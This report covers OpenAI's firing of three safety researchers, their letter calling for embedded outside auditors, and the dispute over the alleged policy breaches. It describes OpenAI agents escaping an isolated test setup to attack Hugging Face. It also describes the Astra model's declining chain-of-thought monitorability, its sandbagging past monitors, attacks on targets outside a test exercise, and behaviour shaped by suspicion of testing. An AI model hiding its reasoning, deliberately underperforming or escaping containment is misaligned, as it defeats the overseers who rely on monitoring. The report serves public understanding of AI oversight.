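# The fired OpenAI researchers' call for outside safety audits of OpenAI

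## Who are the three researchers, and what led to their letter?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, fired three of its AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. Their job was to keep the company's AI systems from causing serious harm. On 8 October they published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the groups that oversee safety at the company. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to make sure that people can still monitor its models, and to let its staff work openly with outside safety groups.

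OpenAI says it agrees with these recommendations, so the open dispute is over why it fired the three researchers who made them. The company alleges that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information more than once, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three deny wrongdoing and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

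### Agents, monitoring and audits

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a computer or a network. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent can keep working for hours with nobody approving each step, so the people running it need some other way to know what it is doing.

One way is to read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares this to thinking aloud. If the written reasoning matches what the model then does, a person or a second AI system reading it can spot a plan to cheat on a test or get around a restriction. The researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a model's behaviour and intentions can be judged from such evidence.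 A developer can lose monitorability if a new training method or design produces a more capable model whose written reasoning is sparser, harder to follow, or a poorer guide to its actions.

OpenAI tests its own models before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document from May 2026, describes running a set of evaluations on a model, comparing the results with risk tiers OpenAI has defined, and recording why OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI therefore chooses the tests and interprets the results for models it built. Under the framework, it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so consulting them is optional.

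In an outside audit, a different organisation examines the model, its safeguards or the developer's conduct, and reaches its own view. How much it can learn depends on what the developer lets it see. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Testing at that stage is too late to catch problems during training or the company's internal use of the model. Apollo argues that auditors should work inside the company, with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo has an interest in this, since it is one of the organisations that would do the work, but its point about timing holds regardless. The incident that made the issue urgent happened during internal testing.

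### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems in an environment designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but agents had begun exchanging messages in May. The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini; roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. For about a week OpenAI did not know its agents were behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, staff found the evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21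 July. OpenAI has since called the episode a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

OpenAI then asked two outside nonprofits to study what had happened, an unusual step for an AI developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI models and studies the risk of people losing control of them, and Redwood Research does AI safety research. OpenAI gave them internal records, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity with the chains of thought intact. Two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed had worked on its side of the investigation.

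### The three researchers

Most public information about the researchers' careers comes from their own letter. Press accounts agree with the letter on the parts that matter most to the dispute. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak's and Balesni's roles in the Hugging Face investigation the same way the letter does.

Tomek Korbak wrote his doctoral thesis on using reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward, to get language models to behave as people intend. He applied such techniques at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, before joining OpenAI to work on chain-of-thought monitorability. There he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in Astra, its newest generation of models. He was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and he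 says he lost his job because of that role.

Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023. He studied misalignment there, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and by the letter's account was among the first to notice models becoming aware that they were being evaluated. At OpenAI he designed and ran work on similar questions and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also working with other AI companies on joint commitments to prevent a loss of monitorability, which meant talking often to people outside OpenAI.

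Jasmine Wang was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, later led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Forlini describes her as a program manager on the safety team. She co-led its work on safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI published the document on 28 September, the same week it dismissed her. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed an open letter that adopted the term. Nothing public connects her with the Hugging Face investigation.

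Before joining OpenAI, the three researchers started a position paper with others from across the industry, *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*. Two of the three were lead authors.

### The bodies they wrote to

The letter has three addressees with rather different powers.

The Safety and Security Committee is the strongest. OpenAI does business through a for-profit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, keeps some control over it. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. Regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the deal when they agreed to this structure in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the agreements, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can even halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026),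 a campaign group critical of the restructuring.

The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up others. Its authority beyond releases is less clear because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much say the committee has over internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to support their oversight of the company.

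The letter reached at least one committee member with strong views on the subject. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, had joined the committee a month earlier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

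OpenAI (2025) describes its internal Safety Advisory Group as a "cross-functional body" that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. The group's recommendations inform the written justification that OpenAI prepares before accepting a model's remaining risk, and it can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That framework does not give the group the power to block a release by itself. An older policy, the Preparedness Framework, makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, so its technical judgement should carry weight even when others make the final decision.

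There is very little information about the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers list it with the other two as holding "oversight responsibility for safety", but the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention it, and it is unclear what the council can decide.

None of these bodies is known to have power over hiring and firing. The researchers wrote to them because they believed the dismissals, and the way OpenAI handled them, directly affected safety. They feared that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or deal with outside experts.

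### From the incident to the letter and after

The whole industry was tense in the months before the dismissals. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies besides Hugging Face, and in September a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a public warning about where the technology was heading. Several AI executives called for slower development. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators wider access, which he described as "employee level". OpenAI dismissed the three researchers less than three weeks later.

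The exact day of the dismissals is uncertain, and accounts vary between late September and 1 October. OpenAI dated them only to "last week" in a post of Friday 9 October, quoted in CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on Thursday 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed it that day in a statement to CBS News, reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). These dates put the dismissals between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October.

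OpenAI replied to the letter within a day, writing that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave no further detail about what the three had done.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–21 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI takes responsibility on 21 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report on the incident; METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page analysis covering 7 to 13 July |
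| 12 September | Altman pledges employee-level access for outside evaluators |
| 28 September – 1 October | OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
| 1 October | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes the first report of the dismissals |
| 8 October | The three publish their letter, along with individual statements on X |
| 9 October | OpenAI replies on X, defends the dismissals and says it agrees with the recommendations |
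| 22 October | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes a further account of the dismissals |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its first embedded assessors |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in the November programme: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the three researchers had feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It adds that this has not happened, but that the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

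## What does the letter ask for, and why does it want outside auditors?

The recommendations fill just over one of the letter's four pages. In the rest, the researchers introduce themselves, answer the charges against them and explain why they wrote. Korbak and colleagues call these "parting recommendations", and all concern things OpenAI had already promised or, by the researchers' account, had long valued.

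### The three recommendations

The researchers begin by asking OpenAI to "adhere to last month's public commitments to embed third-party safety auditors", by which they mean above all Sam Altman's pledge of 12 September. They want auditors to have "ongoing, employee-like access". "Ongoing" would rule out a few days of testing before each release. The researchers don't define "employee-like", and OpenAI's own staff have very different levels of access depending on their jobs. They feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, or that it would keep its auditors but give them "much more limited access and scope". Outsiders would find reduced access harder to spot, since OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had auditors.

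The researchers also write that AI companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on monitorability for safety. Part of the worry is that a company that gives up a more capable but less readable design may lose ground to a rival that adopts it. The letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on wanting to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures" (an architecture is a model's basic design). The researchers ask OpenAI to support employees who are trying to agree on limits across the industry, which had been part of Balesni's job.

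Finally, they want OpenAI to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside safety groups. They ask the company to reaffirm this publicly, to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups, and to circulate the letter among staff. This recommendation is closest to their own case, because they say OpenAI dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also picks up on this part, highlighting the "chilling" effect the firings might have on employees.

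Clearer written rules make sense whichever side is right about the dismissals. They might have stopped the three researchers from breaking OpenAI's policies, or protected them if they broke none. But the researchers also ask for openness, which clear rules don't guarantee. OpenAI could set a clear rule that forbids staff any contact with outside groups unless a manager approves it in writing, and that would end the quick, informal exchange the researchers want to protect.

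Two of the three were also interviewed on *Machine Gods*, a podcast that the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose launched with NPR in late October. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the launch notice, describes the episode as a chance for the researchers to tell their side of the story and explain what worries them now that they have left. It doesn't mention audits, so the letter is the better guide to what they want from auditors.

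### The argument for outside auditors

The letter's title is the conclusion of an argument that the researchers never set out in order. Pieced together from different pages, it goes roughly like this:

1. Safety staff at OpenAI see the risks of its models before anyone else does.
2. They rely on outside experts to work out how to deal with those risks.
3. Outside work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 helped alert the world to what was happening at the frontier of AI.
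4. Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and nobody yet knows how to develop or deploy unmonitorable models safely.
5. Therefore OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own, and it should keep its promise to bring auditors inside.

The researchers assert, without supporting the claim, that safety staff see risks first. This is plausible in general, since employees work with models for months before the public does. But in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents only after the victim had announced it. They had the records all along but had not looked at the right ones. This weakens the researchers' premise but strengthens their case for outside audits, because a second group with the same access could spot problems that insiders miss.

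The letter supports its claim that staff need outside expertise with the researchers' own experience. Korbak and Balesni had both worked closely with outsiders, so they know this work first-hand. They also have an obvious reason to stress its value, because they are partly defending their own outside contacts.

A larger problem is that a need for expertise supports open exchange with outside groups, but not audits in particular. A collaborator helps a colleague solve a problem, whereas an auditor has to judge whether the colleague solved it, and may have to say no. The researchers use "auditors", "independent evaluators", "external safety organizations" and "partnerships" almost interchangeably. The usual reason for wanting auditors is that a company under commercial pressure will tend to judge its own safeguards leniently. ABC News reported that the three had accused OpenAI of putting corporate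 interests ahead of safety, but that accusation does not appear in the letter. Its tone towards the company is warm, and the researchers write that they are "immensely proud" to have worked there. That may have been tactful, given whom they were addressing, but it left out the best argument for having auditors.

The letter has only one sentence on how the summer's outside work alerted the world, but the public record gives the claim more support. METR and Redwood Research's findings on the incident reached a wider audience when Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, interviewed one of the three investigators under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Hugging Face had announced the attack and OpenAI had admitted responsibility weeks earlier, so the outsiders did not break the news. METR and Redwood added an independent account of how the agents had behaved and reasoned.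 Because they were investigating a well-known episode after a public embarrassment, their work is weak evidence of what an auditor would find in an ordinary month.

The best-supported premise is that monitorability is falling, though the letter contains hardly any of the evidence. The researchers say monitorability "is degrading" and quote Pachocki, who called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They could have cited measurements that OpenAI had published five weeks earlier.

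Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone could accept all of them and instead decide that OpenAI should hire more safety researchers, publish more of its data, or slow down. The argument for embedding auditors also depends on outsiders with employee-like access noticing or reporting things that staff cannot or will not. The Hugging Face investigation makes that believable, but the letter gives no further support for it.

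### How monitorability fell

Two of the letter's signatories, Korbak and Balesni, had warned of this in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was then at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as an opportunity that the industry might easily lose. Their co-authors included Mark Chen and David Farhi of OpenAI, several researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Barnes of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose organizations later investigated OpenAI.

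The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. First, a model can do only so much computation before it produces its next word, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back, much as a person uses scratch paper. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Neither is guaranteed to last. More reinforcement learning might push the reasoning away from ordinary language, and training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning might teach a model to hide its intentions. A new architecture might let a model carry its reasoning forward as internal numbers without writing anything down. The paper recommends that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

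OpenAI did publish the bad results for Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* noted that Pachocki had warned about "unchecked alien intelligence" at the launch.

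To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra did. In one kind of test, OpenAI adds a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint changed Astra's answer. Depending on the test, the monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. The score is essentially the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

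When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that Astra writes less. Its reasoning is often short and sometimes empty, which leaves the monitor with little or no evidence, and the gap narrows when Astra writes more. More troubling, the gap remained on two test sets even then. In those tests, something OpenAI had planted in the task shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a plausible independent justification. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but one that saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, mostly did worse.

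OpenAI also switched off Astra's written reasoning and found that the model could do far more without it than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of task Astra can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra therefore depends less on written reasoning, and the 2025 paper's argument from necessity covers fewer tasks than it did.

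Astra can also change how it writes its reasoning when instructed. OpenAI gave it ordinary exam questions with an instruction about how to reason, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout. In chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time and Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it had been given, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A model that can do this when a user asks could in principle do it to mislead a monitor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can disguise reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so for now the danger is mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

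OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it behaves better than Sol. The figures in the system card point both ways:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about how to reason | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Share of those tasks in which the written reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |
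| Runs in which the model falsified data in Apollo Research's simulated research task | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

Astra misbehaved less and suspected a test more often, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check works only if Astra's suspicions appear in its written reasoning, and Astra writes down less than its predecessors did.

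Korbak and another researcher, Marcus Williams, had publicly expressed deep concern about Astra's monitorability, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast also quotes Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, warning that scaling up "opaque recurrence" could destroy chain-of-thought monitorability. The term refers to designs in which a model passes its reasoning from step to step in a form that people cannot read. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. It found that the control grew during reinforcement learning, but was still investigating why.

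This uncertainty makes the researchers' second recommendation harder to follow than it looks. If OpenAI cannot say what caused the last decline, it may not know which developments will cause the next one until it has trained a model. Following the recommendation would require OpenAI to measure monitorability repeatedly during training and be prepared to stop.

OpenAI's published position is also looser than the researchers' wording. The company wrote in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This allows some further decline in monitoring, and more if OpenAI finds such methods. The researchers would allow none while companies still depend on monitoring. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations but did not say which standard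 it meant.

### Why this makes auditors more necessary and their work harder

When a model's reasoning is full and readable, a company or an outsider with the transcripts can learn a lot from it with little effort. As the reasoning becomes less complete or harder to read, people have to examine how the company trained the model, the numerical activity inside the network, and records of how the model behaved during internal use. Nearly all of this exists only inside the company. An outsider testing the finished model through an ordinary account can see none of it, which is a good reason to want access more like an employee's.

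Falling monitorability also leaves more to judgement, because somebody has to decide how much decline is tolerable and whether a new monitoring method is good enough to replace an old one. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI promised to release its new model "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring", even though OpenAI had found in its own tests that merely telling Astra about such a monitor could make it cut its reasoning short. OpenAI's monitors also look at actions, so the promise is more reasonable than that finding suggests. But whether the whole system still works has to be tested, and OpenAI has a large commercial stake in the result. OpenAI has since included monitoring systems among the subjects of its November programme of embedded assessments.

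Auditors also rely on chains of thought. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning when they studied the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had written out as little of their reasoning as Astra often does, METR and Redwood would have had much less evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

Apollo's test of Astra illustrates this. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model and could see its chain of thought on two of them. It looked for deception and sabotage in six test environments and found little of either. The very low rate of falsified data in the table above comes from this test. Astra's chain of thought included mentions of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra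 so often showed awareness of being tested and the time was so short. Apollo couldn't compare this awareness with that of Astra's immediate predecessor, Sol, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty interpreting tests that did find bad behaviour. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to get malicious code into a simulated open-source project. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. The institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's behaviour,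 so it did not know how worried to be about real systems. It learned of the problem only because Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility. If a later model suspected the same thing but its chain of thought was blank, auditors would have only the raw counts and no hint that they might be misleading.

Monitoring a model's actions can fill part of the gap, because OpenAI found that many highly destructive acts are conspicuous enough to catch without reading any reasoning. A model that deliberately does badly on a test is harder to catch, because from the outside its failure looks like a lack of ability. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra, when told to, could underperform in this way without its monitors noticing. This is a particular problem for auditors, who often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that the field needs auditing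 techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. One candidate, which it calls activation monitoring, reads a model's internal activity directly. Auditors would need access to the inside of the network to do the same, and it is unclear whether the letter's phrase "employee-like access" covers that.

### What the researchers did not ask for

The researchers ask OpenAI to keep a voluntary commitment, and they appeal to its mission and ask its oversight bodies to make sure the company does. They name METR because they feared OpenAI would end that relationship, but they don't ask OpenAI to hire any particular auditor, and another competent organisation could do the job they describe. They also don't call for legislation or ask for their jobs back.

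They also don't ask that auditors be free to publish, which fits badly with their own argument. METR and Redwood could help alert the world only because their writing was public. An auditor with full access and a strict confidentiality agreement might still improve safety by telling OpenAI's staff about problems they had missed. But such an audit would do nothing for public understanding, and outsiders would have to take OpenAI's word for what the auditor had found.

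The researchers do not propose that auditors have the power to stop a release. Leaving this out is defensible, because the Safety and Security Committee can already halt one, and auditors who only report their findings may get access more easily than auditors who can block a product. But the auditors would then need a way to reach the committee without going through the managers whose work they are examining. The researchers did not ask for such a channel, although they addressed the letter first to the committee's members.

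The requests were modest, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to agree to them within a day. The company could endorse embedded auditors, monitorability and open dialogue without deciding how much an auditor may see, whom the auditor reports to, or how far monitorability may fall before training has to stop.

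## What did OpenAI accuse the researchers of, and how do they answer?

OpenAI endorsed the researchers' recommendations within a day, but it has never told the public what they did wrong. Outsiders have to piece the charge together from three sources that don't match: OpenAI's short statements, newspaper reports about its internal investigation, and what the researchers remember managers telling them as they left. The best-known charge, that the researchers passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation, comes mainly from the newspapers. OpenAI's own statements are vaguer, but in one respect they go further.

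### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI made its first statement on 1 October, the day the story broke, when a spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". With that wording, OpenAI accused them of breaching its procedures without claiming that any information had left the company. Mishandling could mean sending a document to the wrong person, keeping it on a personal device, or reading something meant for someone else. The spokesperson also spoke of a pattern of misconduct.

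The next statement was an internal memo by an unnamed research leader. OpenAI told NPR it had shared the memo with staff on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter. The research leader agreed "strongly" with their recommendations, so people at the company must already have had them. The researchers' letter mentions "every person on this email thread", which suggests they emailed it before publishing it. The research leader also praised the three for their work on AI safety and denied that OpenAI had fired them in retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary based largely on TechCrunch's and CNBC's reporting.

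On Friday 9 October OpenAI replied on X to the published letter. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News) and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News). It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

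OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It gave TechCrunch much the same answer, but did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns. In its reply to Fortune, it again described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

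These replies are barely compatible. If the misconduct went "beyond" work with an outside evaluator, that work was presumably part of the complaint. Forlini reports only that OpenAI made no link to METR, not that it denied one. So OpenAI has come close to accusing the three of improper dealings with an outside group, but it hasn't done so outright in any published statement.

The post of 9 October goes further than the replies. OpenAI's statement to NPR could be true even if the only other misconduct was Jasmine Wang opening an executive's email, which had nothing to do with outside evaluators. But the researchers describe that episode in their letter, so when OpenAI wrote of a breach "beyond" the letter, it was claiming that they had left something out, though it has not said what.

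OpenAI always refers to the three researchers as a group, so "more than once" might mean that each of them broke the rules repeatedly, or that each broke a different rule once. The first would be a much more serious finding.

### What *The Wall Street Journal* reported

The claim about an outside organisation goes back to the *Journal*'s first story. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the paper reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation. The researchers write that they did not take the news of their firing to the media. If so, the *Journal* heard about it from someone else.

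The paper's second report, on 22 October, was far more specific, and two outlets summarised it the next day. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that security staff summoned the researchers in September and told them to unlock their own phones and open their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

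Security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically after a chosen time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use was not the sole reason for the firings. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI's public statement of 9 October did not mention Signal.

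The researchers' contact with Greenblatt was unsurprising. He had co-written the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability with Korbak and Balesni, and he took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Redwood and METR also spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system. All of this was public or had OpenAI's approval. The damaging part of the report is the suspicion about model designs, and neither summary describes a message in which one of the three disclosed a design.

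The disappearing messages are weak evidence of that. Many people turn the setting on out of habit, and someone investigating a break-in has good reason to prefer an encrypted app. But OpenAI also had good reason to object, because its agents had just attacked another company and it would want a full record of what its staff told outsiders about the attack. With the messages deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether anyone leaked.

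Free Press Journal's summary says OpenAI suspected all three researchers of passing on designs, while EconoTimes attributes disappearing messages to only "some" of them. Neither outlet names those who used them, and what security staff found on one phone may not have been on the others.

Korbak and colleagues published their letter two weeks before this report and didn't mention Signal, Greenblatt or the phone inspections in it. Someone who read only the letter wouldn't know that OpenAI's security team had gone through the researchers' messages before the company fired them, though the omission doesn't make the letter false. What they left out could be part of what OpenAI meant by a breach "beyond" the letter, but OpenAI has not confirmed that.

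Free Press Journal also mentions that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Nothing connects the three researchers to that case, but the arrest may help explain why the company was so worried about leaks.

### Tomek Korbak and METR

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says the only reason he was given was "the way I communicated with METR", and that nobody told him what he had said or done, or when, or put anything in writing.

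He answered on X, "Talking to METR was my job." That is true, because he was METR's technical point of contact, but it only rules out contact with METR as the offence. It leaves open what he passed on and how he passed it on. If he gave METR material that OpenAI had decided to withhold, he overrode the company on how much investigators get to see, which is the central question in any outside investigation. If METR was entitled to the material but he sent it over an app OpenAI had not approved, he broke a procedural rule, and one might expect a warning.

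In the letter, the researchers defend Korbak by saying that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They add that close communication was essential to building trust with the investigators. OpenAI says that the three violated "clear policies". Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule about confidential information while still working out the rules for an investigation that requires sharing that information with outsiders. Whether Korbak broke a clear rule would then depend on whether the general rule or the unfinished ones covered what he did.

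In his defence, the researchers write that he "made every effort" to act within the policies "as they then stood" and "did his best" to handle the matter with care. They don't write that he never broke a rule. Someone who suspected that he had slipped up might put it like this, but so might someone who couldn't make a specific denial because his employer had refused to tell him which rule he was supposed to have broken.

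Korbak's account and the *Journal*'s appear to conflict over which organisation OpenAI had in mind. Korbak heard that the problem was METR, but the *Journal* later named Greenblatt, who works for Redwood. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Greenblatt was working on METR's investigation, so a manager might have described messages to him as communication with METR.

METR should know what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR on the firings. Its silence is weak evidence of who is right, since METR may well have been negotiating with OpenAI at the time. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and METR turned out to be one of them.

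### Mikita Balesni and his work with other companies

Balesni's account of his exit call is similar to Korbak's, but the accusation is more serious. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and replied, "I never shared company IP." His denial is firmer than anything in the researchers' letter.

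Balesni's work on joint commitments with other companies made him especially vulnerable to such a charge. Companies can't easily agree to avoid a kind of model design without discussing it, and their model designs are among their most valuable secrets. So he had to say enough to make the talks useful without revealing what OpenAI was building.

The researchers write that Balesni "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them" and checked in with the managers he reported to. They therefore acknowledge that he shared materials outside the company, but whether he removed enough remains in dispute. He and OpenAI's security team may have disagreed about what counted as sensitive, in which case he could have acted in good faith and still broken the policy. "Checked in" could mean that a manager approved each document, or that his manager knew roughly what he was doing.

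The strongest part of Balesni's defence is his claim that he worked "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", meaning the company's top executives. His letter was addressed partly to board members, who could have denied the claim if it were false, so people at the top probably did know about the project. But they could have supported it without seeing the materials he sent out, so their support doesn't settle whether those materials contained something they shouldn't have.

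Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". Refusing would be harder to justify than staying silent in public, because a private letter wouldn't air accusations against former employees or reveal secrets to outsiders. The three already know whatever secrets they are supposed to have mishandled. OpenAI might still refuse out of caution about a possible lawsuit, since a former employee's lawyer could use a written reason.

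### Jasmine Wang and the executive's email

Wang wrote on X that OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. That stated reason has nothing to do with outside safety organisations.

She acknowledges that she had access and opened a sensitive message, but wrote that "none of this was hidden." According to her and the letter, OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her email program showed the executive's messages together with her own, without marking whose they were. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive "within minutes", and asked IT again to remove her access.

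If this is accurate, it is hard to see why it would be a firing offence. Wang originally had permission, tried to give up the access, and reported her own mistake. Her account is also unusually easy to check, because OpenAI should have her requests to IT, any written message in which she told the executive, and probably a log of which emails she opened and when. She would be taking a considerable risk by publishing a story that OpenAI could disprove from its own records.

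Her account explains only one opened email, but OpenAI alleges repeated violations. She might have opened others that appear in the log, or the allegation might refer to Korbak or Balesni. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that it fired her over the email, nor has it publicly disputed the details of her account.

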